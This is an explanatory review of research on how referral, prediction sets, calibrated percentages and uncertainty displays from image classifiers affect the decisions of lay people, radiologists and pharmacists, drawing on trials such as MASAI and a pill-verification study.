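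Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become invasive, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of the women diagnosed with it may have received treatment they didn't need. Others may have avoided an invasive cancer later, but the study's follow-up was too short to tell.

### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

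Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and new ones that grew quickly. If AI-supported screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results after two years of follow-up:

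| | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and 44% less reading for radiologists. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

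The higher sensitivity is statistically significant and held for invasive cancers, so it doesn't come only from finding more early, possibly harmless ones. But interval cancers are a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to study. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. England launched a larger trial at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

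MASAI also differed from referral based on doubt, because it assigned radiologists according to the AI's estimate of cancer risk. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. A mammogram that the AI confidently rated as suspicious therefore got two readers, while a mammogram with a middling score got only one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share with a single reader at about 90%. No woman received her result from the AI alone.

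The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The trial compared the combined system with standard reading, so it can't measure the effect of each part. Removing one reader is very unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the additional detections probably came from the marks and from closer attention to high-risk mammograms. The triage saved most of the reading time.

A mammogram that scores below 10 can still contain cancer. In a retrospective comparison of two versions of the same AI, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with the version used in MASAI, but only 45.0% of the interval cancers did. With a newer version, the share rose to 93.5% for cancers found at screening but barely changed for interval cancers, at 44.5%. With either version, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some may have been invisible at screening,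 in which case a second reader wouldn't have helped.

### What the reviewer is told

Researchers who simulate referral usually assume people label an image the same way whether or not they know an AI has referred it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. Automatic cameras there often take pictures with no animal in them, and the researchers used an AI to try to filter these out.

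The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and only 57.7% of those it referred, so its referrals were a useful sign of likely error. Referring about 1% of photographs would have cut the monthly review time from roughly 300 hours to three. The researchers then recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 referred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the AI had referred the photograph, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both the note and the prediction.

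With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs. Telling them only that the AI had deferred raised this to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but didn't test this explanation.

Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but wrong ones lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. A system that refers an image to a person should therefore probably hide its prediction, at least until the reviewer has decided.

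Participants also had more trouble with the photographs that the AI got wrong. When they didn't see its prediction, they correctly labelled 66.3% of the photographs it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. At these rates, they would label about 60 of every 100 referred photographs correctly, only about two more than the AI, although experts might do better.

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in hospital patients from chest X-rays, laboratory results and medical histories. For each patient, an AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid 28 predictions, most of them wrong, and displayed "the model defers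 to you" instead.

The results for those 28 predictions were:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses right | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms among patients without the condition | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more conditions than they had without AI. The 35% increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, though the increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance.

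Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had first confirmed that they understood it. They may also have focused on the conditions that had a visible prediction. This problem might not arise when a system withholds its whole answer, as in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. If missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than giving an unnecessary course of antibiotics, referral could increase harm while barely changing accuracy.

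The researchers knew which predictions were wrong and chose by hand which ones to hide. A real uncertainty signal would also fail to hide some confident errors, so clinicians would face both problems.

### Patients who have to travel

The burden of a referral on a patient can be much greater than a few minutes of an expert's time. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screened eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs for low quality. Clinics often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough.

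Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. If these burdens raise the penalty for a referral from 5 to 20 in the earlier example, Chow's threshold falls from 95% to 80%. Taking the photographs in a darker room would also reduce referrals, without allowing more errors. Some patients may never make the journey, in which case the referral doesn't protect them.

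### Groups that referral leaves behind

Referral can raise average accuracy while doing little for the patients who need it most. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined this in three datasets of photographs or X-rays and two of text. In each dataset, some feature usually accompanied a label but did not determine it, and classifiers learned to rely on that feature.

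One task was to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then label an untreated patient healthy with too much confidence to trigger a referral, even though untreated patients have the most to gain from a correct diagnosis.

As the classifiers withheld more of their least confident labels, average accuracy rose in all five collections. Accuracy in the worst group rose only slowly in one of the text collections, fell in a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, and sometimes rose and sometimes fell in the other three, including the chest X-rays.

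A short calculation shows how referral can lower a group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues define the margin as the confidence for a right label and minus the confidence for a wrong one, on a scale where 0 means that two labels are equally likely. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system refers every image with a confidence below 1:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without referral | Accuracy of the labels still given |
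| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

In the group with an average margin of −0.5, most labels are wrong and the wrong ones tend to be more confident, so the system withholds a larger share of the right labels than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, a group's accuracy without referral determines whether withholding more labels steadily raises or lowers accuracy among the labels that remain.

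Their figures cover only the images that the system still labels itself. A group could benefit overall if good reviewers handle its referred images, but the system's confident errors would remain. Gaps between groups can also be deliberate, as with the lender in the second section.

Improving the classifier before adding referral was the remedy that worked. Jones and colleagues trained models to perform well on the worst-performing group instead of only on average, and withholding doubtful labels then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires someone to record which group each training image belongs to, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

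## Do ordinary people label images better when shown the model's doubt?

An app can show users the classifier's uncertainty about an image instead of sending the image to an expert. It can display a percentage, or a prediction set (a list of possible labels that gets longer as uncertainty rises), and let the user pick the label. In online experiments, people who saw such displays labelled more images correctly on average than people without help. But they did not always do better than people who saw a simpler list of the classifier's top predictions, and on some images the classifier's suggestions made people less accurate.

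### Lists that get shorter when the model is sure

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 600 paid participants and three tasks, two of which used text. They preregistered the trial, publishing their main comparisons before collecting the data. In the image task, 150 people each labelled 100 photographs from ObjectNet, choosing from 20 household objects. Each photograph appeared for 0.22 seconds, which made the task harder.

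A third of these people had no help, a third saw the classifier's three most likely labels, and a third saw a prediction set. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, but the prediction sets were much shorter on average. The researchers told participants how often the lists contained the right label, but did not show them the classifier's confidence in each label.

They report the results as effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size can be converted into the chance that a random person from one group outscores a random person from the other:

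| Comparison | Effect size | Chance that the first scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction set against no help | 0.8 | 71% |
| Prediction set against three labels | 0.5 | 64% |
| Three labels against no help | 0.3 | 58% |

The last difference could be due to chance. On these photographs, all three groups were more accurate than the classifier's top label, which was right 83.3% of the time. In a text task, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with three labels, an effect size of 0.4.

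Sets helped most when they contained a single label, so it is hard to say how much people gained from seeing the model's doubt. Even someone who never noticed that the sets varied in size would have had fewer wrong labels to choose from. When the researchers switched to a weaker classifier, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time, fewer sets contained a single label and the sets helped people less.

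People with prediction sets chose a label from the set 95% of the time, close to the 94% of cases in which the researchers had promised it would contain the correct label. People shown three labels chose one of them 97% of the time. The close match between 95% and 94% is encouraging but, like calibration, it concerns an average. People could choose labels outside the set exactly as often as the set is wrong, but do so for photographs where it is right.

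The classifier was poor at recognising some objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets. People with prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. The sets tended to help on objects that the classifier recognised better than people did, such as backpacks and bottle openers. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, but they warn that when a model does poorly on a particular group, the people who use it can do poorly on that group too. An average gain would hide this, as it did with referral.

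### Frost, snow and a thousand labels

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave people a much longer list of possible labels and worse pictures. They recruited 600 people and excluded one. Each participant labeled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from the dataset's thousand labels. The researchers had added heavy blur, frost or snow to 12 of the 16 photographs.

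One group labeled images without help. The second saw the classifier's top label with its softmax confidence, and the third saw the ten most likely labels with their softmax confidences. The fourth saw a prediction set designed to contain the right label 95% of the time, with its labels listed in order of likelihood but without confidences. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set.

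The displays differed much more on particular kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as easy if the classifier gave its true label a probability of at least about 0.49:

| Images | Average set length | Accuracy with one label | With ten labels | With a prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
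| Damaged, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Damaged, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy undamaged images, people did no better with prediction sets than with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. The lead for prediction sets in the first row could be due to chance. It did not extend to hard undamaged images with longer sets, which averaged about 50 labels. Accuracy with a set fell to 52.8% on those images.

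The hard, damaged images matter most for safety because the classifier's top label was wrong on 19 of the 20. Without help, people were right 23.6% of the time on those with shorter prediction sets and 52.2% of the time on those with longer ones. When people saw the top label, they over-relied on it even though the classifier's confidence was displayed beside it, and their accuracy fell to 16.9% and 40.9%. Seeing the prediction sets nearly doubled accuracy on the images with shorter sets and made almost no difference on those with longer ones.

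Each of these groups contained only ten images, so the exact percentages might change with other photographs. The sets were also unusually reliable, containing the right label for nine of the ten images in each group. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage on damaged images was more often around 80%. Where coverage is even lower, a long list might mislead people as the shorter ones did.

An app can't determine which row of the table applies, because "hard" depends on the true label and the app has only the length of the set. Participants didn't seem to know which display helped them most. When Zhang and colleagues asked how much they would pay to keep their display for another 16 images, people with prediction sets offered $1.78 on average for help that had earned them about $0.98. People with the other two displays also offered about twice what the help was worth.

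### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments gave people different kinds of prediction sets and compared them with different alternatives:

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible labels | 20 | 1,000 |
| Average set length | 1.7 | 2.6 to 91, depending on the kind of image |
| Alternatives | Three labels without confidences | One or ten labels with confidences |
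| How often the alternative contained the right label | About as often as the set | As often on easy images, much less often on hard, damaged ones |

In the first experiment, the fixed list did not show the classifier's doubt and was almost twice as long as the average set. The sets therefore had two advantages and no obvious drawback. The second experiment compared two ways of expressing doubt, because only the alternatives to the sets displayed confidences.

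People then did better on easy images with the alternatives. The right label was already at the top, and a set of 20 or 30 labels mostly added wrong ones. Even on easy damaged images, where the sets were shorter and averaged five labels, people were less accurate with them than with ten labels shown with confidences, although both always contained the right label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the confidences helped people find it.

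The ten-label list contained the right label for only eight of the 20 hard, damaged images, while the sets contained it for 18. To get the 12 images missing from the ten-label list right, people using that list had to find the label themselves among the thousand.

Both results support using a prediction set when it is short, or when a fixed list would probably omit the right label. A mushroom app with thousands of species would often produce long sets. It might do better to show a few names with confidences when its confidence is fairly high, and withhold its suggestions when the set contains dozens of names. Zhang and colleagues also suggest withholding predictions then, because people did just as well without help on the damaged images with the longest sets.

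### Removing the option to overrule the list

In both experiments, people could choose a label that wasn't on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when people have to choose from the list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 noisy photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, with 16 possible labels. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8%.

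In the strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any label. People were more accurate in the strict version at every setting that worked reasonably well.

A numerical example makes the result less surprising. If a set contains the right label for 95 of 100 photographs, being allowed to choose a label outside it can help with at most five. Someone who goes outside the set on ten of the other 95 gets those ten wrong. In the lenient version, people did find some right labels that the set had omitted, but more often they got a photograph wrong when the right label was in the set. Some of those errors were wrong labels chosen from within the set, which the strict version would also have allowed, so this comparison doesn't fully explain the result.

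People labeled all but the easiest photographs more accurately with shorter sets, as long as the sets still included the right label. Developers therefore have to balance shorter sets against the risk of leaving out the right label. The best balance depends on how people use the sets, so developers have to observe people using them.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sped up this search by assuming that someone who finds the right label in a long list would also have found it in any shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses it in a short list would also have missed it in a longer one. They can then infer from a single answer what would have happened at about half of the possible settings. With 120 calibration photographs there are 120 settings, and about seven answers can replace 120.

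These participants were recruited online to name everyday objects. Preventing an expert from overruling a list is more serious, because the expert may recognise a rare case that was missing from the classifier's training data.

### Right alone, wrong with the system

Average accuracy can rise even when the system misleads some people. If accuracy rises from 76% to 86%, the system may have corrected ten answers in every 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 15 and made five wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts cases of counterfactual harm, in which a person who would have labelled an image correctly alone gets it wrong with the system.

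Nobody can directly observe how often a list of labels turns a right answer into a wrong one, because a person can't label the same image for the first time both with and without the list. But a randomised experiment can give a minimum. On the damaged images with the longest sets, Zhang and colleagues' participants were right 52.2% of the time alone and 30.1% of the time when shown a list of ten labels. The list must therefore have turned at least 22 in every 100 answers from right to wrong, and more if it also corrected some.

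Straitouri and colleagues show how to estimate the harm from a system that forces people to choose from a prediction set before anyone uses it, given only the prediction sets and people's unaided answers. If a set omits the right label, everyone who would have been right alone will be wrong. These are the only harmed answers, assuming that a person who can find the right label among all the options can also find it in a smaller set that contains it.

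The researchers also consider a weaker assumption, which experiments can check: for any given image, shortening a set that still contains the right label never lowers people's average accuracy. Some individuals may then do worse with the shorter set, as long as at least as many others do better. The harm lies between two limits:

h ≤ harm ≤ h + g

Here h is the share of answers that are right without help on images whose set omits the right label, and g is the share that are wrong without help on images whose set contains it. The upper limit holds because, when the set contains the right label, the system corrects at least as many answers as it spoils, and it can correct only answers that would have been wrong without help.

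Suppose someone labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly without help, and the sets omit the right label for 50 images, 30 of which that person would have got right. Then h is 3%. The sets include the right label for 220 of the 240 images the person got wrong, so g is 22%. The harm could be anywhere from 3% to 25%. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide in practice, so useful estimates depend on the stronger assumption, which nobody can test directly.

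To limit the harm, a developer can start with sets that contain every label, which can't cause any, and then shorten them step by step. With n calibration images, each with one unaided answer, the developer must stop before

(harmed answers + 1) / (n + 1)

exceeds the chosen limit. With 199 images, a limit of 5% allows nine harmed answers and a limit of 1% allows only one. This keeps average harm below the limit if the stronger assumption holds and future images and users resemble those in the calibration data.

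Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs with five classifiers, using a statistical model to estimate how accurately people would label the photographs with the sets. They then repeated the test for one classifier using the 2,751 participants' real answers. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm. The sets that gave people the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a developer had to give up some accuracy to stay within it.

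Counterfactual harm counts the answers that a prediction set turns from right to wrong, so it treats every wrong label as equally bad. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that future work weight errors by their consequences. This would make a large difference for mushrooms, because a set that omits a deadly species could force a knowledgeable forager to label it as an edible one, while most other omissions would lead to a harmless mistake. The limit on harm also applies to the average over all users, so the harm could fall mainly on one group.

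### Percentages that people act on

A percentage is shorter than a list, but people have to interpret it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrating the percentage changes how people act on it. Their experiments used rain forecasts and loan applications rather than images. In the first, 150 people saw a forecast chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating.

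Isotonic regression reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's ratings followed the calibrated predictions no more closely than the original ones. One likely reason is that the original probabilities were off by only six to nine percentage points on average. Calibration might matter more for a network that is 40 points overconfident, as some of the satellite classifiers were on cloudy images.

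The researchers then adjusted the percentages for the way people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a model of how people make risky decisions, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. The usual formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value estimated from a survey of Americans. With that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. Their correction approximately reverses the formula, so the screen shows a calibrated 79% as roughly 90%.

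In both tasks, people's ratings followed the predictions more closely with calibration and this correction together than with calibration alone. For loans, however, the combination was not significantly better than correcting the uncalibrated percentages. People's stated trust in the model hardly differed between the displays.

Following a model more closely helps only when the model is right. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings correlated with the model's predictions, not how many decisions turned out well. In a mushroom app, the correction would also raise the displayed confidence of a wrong "edible" label from 79% to roughly 90%. The user would then act more in line with the model's own probability, which is dangerous if that probability is wrong.

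Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Barbosa and colleagues that did use images. Adding class probabilities to a computer's labels for animals did not significantly help people trust the computer appropriately, and sometimes made them more sceptical, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart.

### Learning from an underconfident model

Showing people a model's confidence can also change how sure they are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, this shift can make the person overconfident.

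A trial published in November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, tested whether the same tendency could be useful. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged images without help.

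All participants saw predictions from the same AI model, which was right about 94% of the time. The three groups, of 100 people each, differed only in how they saw the model's confidence. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at least 90% or at most 10% for over 80% of the images. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

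| Display | Calibration error before | Change in calibration error | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, underconfident | 0.063 | −0.020 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | Almost none | +3.0 points |
| Label only | 0.067 | Almost none | +2.6 points |

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between a participant's stated probability and how often such cells were blasts. The improvement reduced the typical gap from about 25 percentage points (an error of 0.063) to about 20. Accuracy began at around 70% and rose by similar amounts in all three groups, so the underconfident display did not make people noticeably better at recognising blasts.

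The novices were far too confident at first, with almost half of their answers either at 10% or below or at 90% or above. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time also has to give many extreme answers, so it can't show a novice how much doubt is appropriate. The underconfident version could show this because its level of confidence was appropriate for someone who is right 70% of the time.

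But people became more cautious about all the cells, and the researchers found no sign that people had learned which cells were hard. The change resembles temperature scaling, which lowers a classifier's confidence without separating its right labels from its wrong ones. A novice who now says 75% instead of 95% may be more willing to ask for help, but will still often ask about cells they don't need help with.

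The result also concerns people's judgement after the AI stops helping them. A display that teaches people caution may work poorly while they are making decisions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI expressed more extreme confidence. The blood-cell trial was a single session of about an hour, so it can't show whether the participants' caution lasted.

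### When a wrong label costs 25 cents

Labelling experiments can show that a display changes people's answers. The researchers assigned displays at random, so if large groups answered differently, the people in them are unlikely to be the reason. Measuring accuracy also shows whether people followed the model more when it was right than when it was wrong, which measuring trust cannot show.

The risk of injury depends on which errors people still make. Suppose people label 1,000 mushrooms with each of two displays. With the first, they make 100 mistakes, including two poisonous mushrooms labelled edible. With the second, they make 80 mistakes, including five poisonous mushrooms labelled edible. The second display would do better in a labelling experiment, but someone using it would be more likely to be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct label, so mislabelling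 a dog's breed cost a participant as much as any other error.

The image experiments also required an answer for every picture. Outside an experiment, a person who sees both an edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike listed as possible labels can throw the mushroom away without deciding which it is. In a labelling experiment they have to choose, and a wrong choice counts against the display even though its warning would have kept them from eating the mushroom. Nizri and colleagues' rain task was closer to a real decision because it asked whether people would cancel an activity, but the activity was imaginary.

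Participants also often learned the right answer immediately. Cresswell and colleagues showed it after every photograph, which gave people 100 chances to learn when to trust the classifier. Someone who uses an app to identify edible mushrooms gets little feedback when it is right, and learns of a deadly mistake only after eating the mushroom. Li and colleagues found that people's own confidence aligned less with the AI's when they saw the right answer after each decision, so people who use an app without such feedback may be more easily swayed by its confidence than participants in these experiments were.

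## Do professionals catch more AI errors when shown uncertainty?

Radiologists, pharmacists and dermatologists know far more about the images they judge than people recruited online, but they also accept wrong answers from AI. Researchers have rarely tested whether showing them the AI's uncertainty helps. In the best test so far, 30 pharmacists checked bottles of pills. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty caught more wrongly filled bottles than those who saw only its advice, but they also rejected more correctly filled bottles and made slightly more mistakes overall.

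### How much a wrong suggestion can sway an expert

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Some of the next 40 were wrong.

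Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment didn't measure how often the radiologists would have been right alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Part of the gap may therefore exist because right suggestions helped them, rather than because wrong ones misled them. But even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

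A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

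Experience therefore protected readers fully against false alarms on brain scans but only partly against wrong mammogram categories. This may be because a reader can inspect a marked blood vessel and dismiss the mark, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up the whole mammogram and gives no particular spot to check. With so few readers, the difference could also be due to chance.

In *ai bias may impair accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests three safeguards: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Teaching alone may not be enough, since Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The pharmacist trial tested something close to showing the probability.

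### Fifty predictions for one bottle of pills

Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle, a pharmacist checks that the pills inside match the prescription. The work is repetitive, and the average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), who report that figure in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, built an AI to help with this check and tested two versions of it.

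In both versions, a neural network identifies the drug from a photograph of the pills in the bottle. The system compares that drug with the one on the prescription and shows whether the imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet) match. Four green ticks mean "accept", and anything else means "reject".

The plain version shows only these four results, while the other adds a histogram of the network's uncertainty. To make the histogram, the system runs the network 50 times on each photograph using Monte Carlo dropout and plots the 50 probabilities for the predicted drug. A tall green peak means the runs gave similar probabilities and the network is confident, while a flat, multicoloured spread means it is uncertain.

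Lester and colleagues randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to each version. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles with the AI and 100 without it, comparing a photograph of each filled bottle with a reference photograph of the right drug. Both groups checked the same bottles with the AI, but the bottles they checked without it were different, so the comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the comparison with no AI.

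The network correctly identified 98.46% of its ordinary test photographs, so a short experiment using them would have included too few mistakes to show how pharmacists handle them. The researchers therefore picked 100 cases, including 21 in which the network misidentified the drug. Its advice was wrong in only 18 of those, because in the other three the bottle held the wrong drug and the network still advised rejecting it. The researchers also filled 24 of the 100 bottles with the wrong drug, far more than a pharmacy would.

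The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. Without the AI there was no advice, so the last column has one figure for all correctly filled bottles and one for all wrongly filled ones:

| The AI's advice | Cases per pharmacist | Plain version | With histogram | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the right drug | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Reject the right drug | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
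| Reject the wrong drug | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Accept the wrong drug | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |

The most dangerous case is the last row, where a pharmacist who follows the advice gives a patient the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram acted as a safeguard here. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 out of 30 decisions. A difference of two decisions could easily be chance. If these were the true rates, a trial would need about 560 such decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the decisions were independent.

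The cases in which the AI correctly advised rejection give better evidence, with 330 decisions in each group. Pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected 317 of these wrong drugs, and those who saw the plain version rejected 303. If we include the bottles that the AI wrongly approved, the histogram group caught 342 of 360 wrong drugs and the other group caught 326.

The histogram group also rejected 86 of 1,140 correctly filled bottles, compared with 52 in the other group, so its overall accuracy was lower, at 93.1% against 94.2%. Without the AI, accuracy was 91.3%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety because it gives a needless second check the same weight as giving a patient the wrong drug.

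### More caution or better judgement?

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt, and that pharmacists became more likely to reject a bottle whatever the AI advised. People will catch more errors if a display only makes them more suspicious, but they would also catch more if they were told to reject more bottles.

This explanation fits the cases where the AI advised accepting the bottle, because the histogram group rejected more of both the right and the wrong drugs. But when the AI advised rejecting the bottle, the histogram group rejected more of the wrong drugs and fewer of the right ones, which the explanation doesn't account for. In those cases, the pharmacists who saw histograms were better at telling good advice from bad, possibly because the histograms were flatter when the AI was wrong.

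The two groups also differed in ways that could have affected the results. The pharmacists with the plain version were 43 years old on average, and five had worked for more than 20 years. In the histogram group, the average age was 36, and one had worked that long. Random assignment often leaves such differences in groups of only 15 people.

In a pharmacy, nearly all bottles contain the right drug, so needless rejections matter more than they did in the trial. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and the AI's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, showing them the histogram would lead them to catch about four more wrong drugs and reject about 500 more right ones, or roughly 120 extra checks for each additional error caught.

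This could still be worthwhile, because a second check takes little time and a wrong drug can put someone in hospital. But people may start to ignore a display whose warnings are nearly always false alarms. In practice there might be fewer needless rejections, because a network that is right 98% of the time would probably produce a histogram showing high confidence for most bottles.

### What the pharmacists looked at and trusted

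Two other papers report on the same 30 pharmacists. They help explain the trial's results but are not independent evidence that the histogram works.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track where the pharmacists looked. Those shown the histogram looked at the pills in the bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds per case, compared with 0.80 seconds both with the plain version and with no AI. In about half of the cases, the histogram was the last thing the pharmacists looked at before deciding.

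Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as a mental burden and recommend the plain version. Lester and colleagues, analysing the same experiment, prefer the histogram. The longer looks don't establish which display is better, because a pharmacist who doubts the AI has to inspect the pills, which is how they would discover a mistake. The histogram group also decided faster on average than the plain group in all four kinds of case, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds, so the histogram does not seem to have slowed them down.

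With either version, pharmacists looked at the pills longer when the AI's advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). They may have noticed that the advice conflicted with what they saw. The cases the network got wrong may also have been harder for people.

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) analysed how much the pharmacists said they trusted the AI after each case. By the end, the histogram group trusted it more (reported p = 0.04). The evidence is weak, because that p-value matches a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

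If the difference is real, higher trust did not make the pharmacists follow the AI more closely. The histogram group accepted fewer of the bottles the AI rightly approved. A survey of trust would therefore have been misleading about how these pharmacists used the AI's advice.

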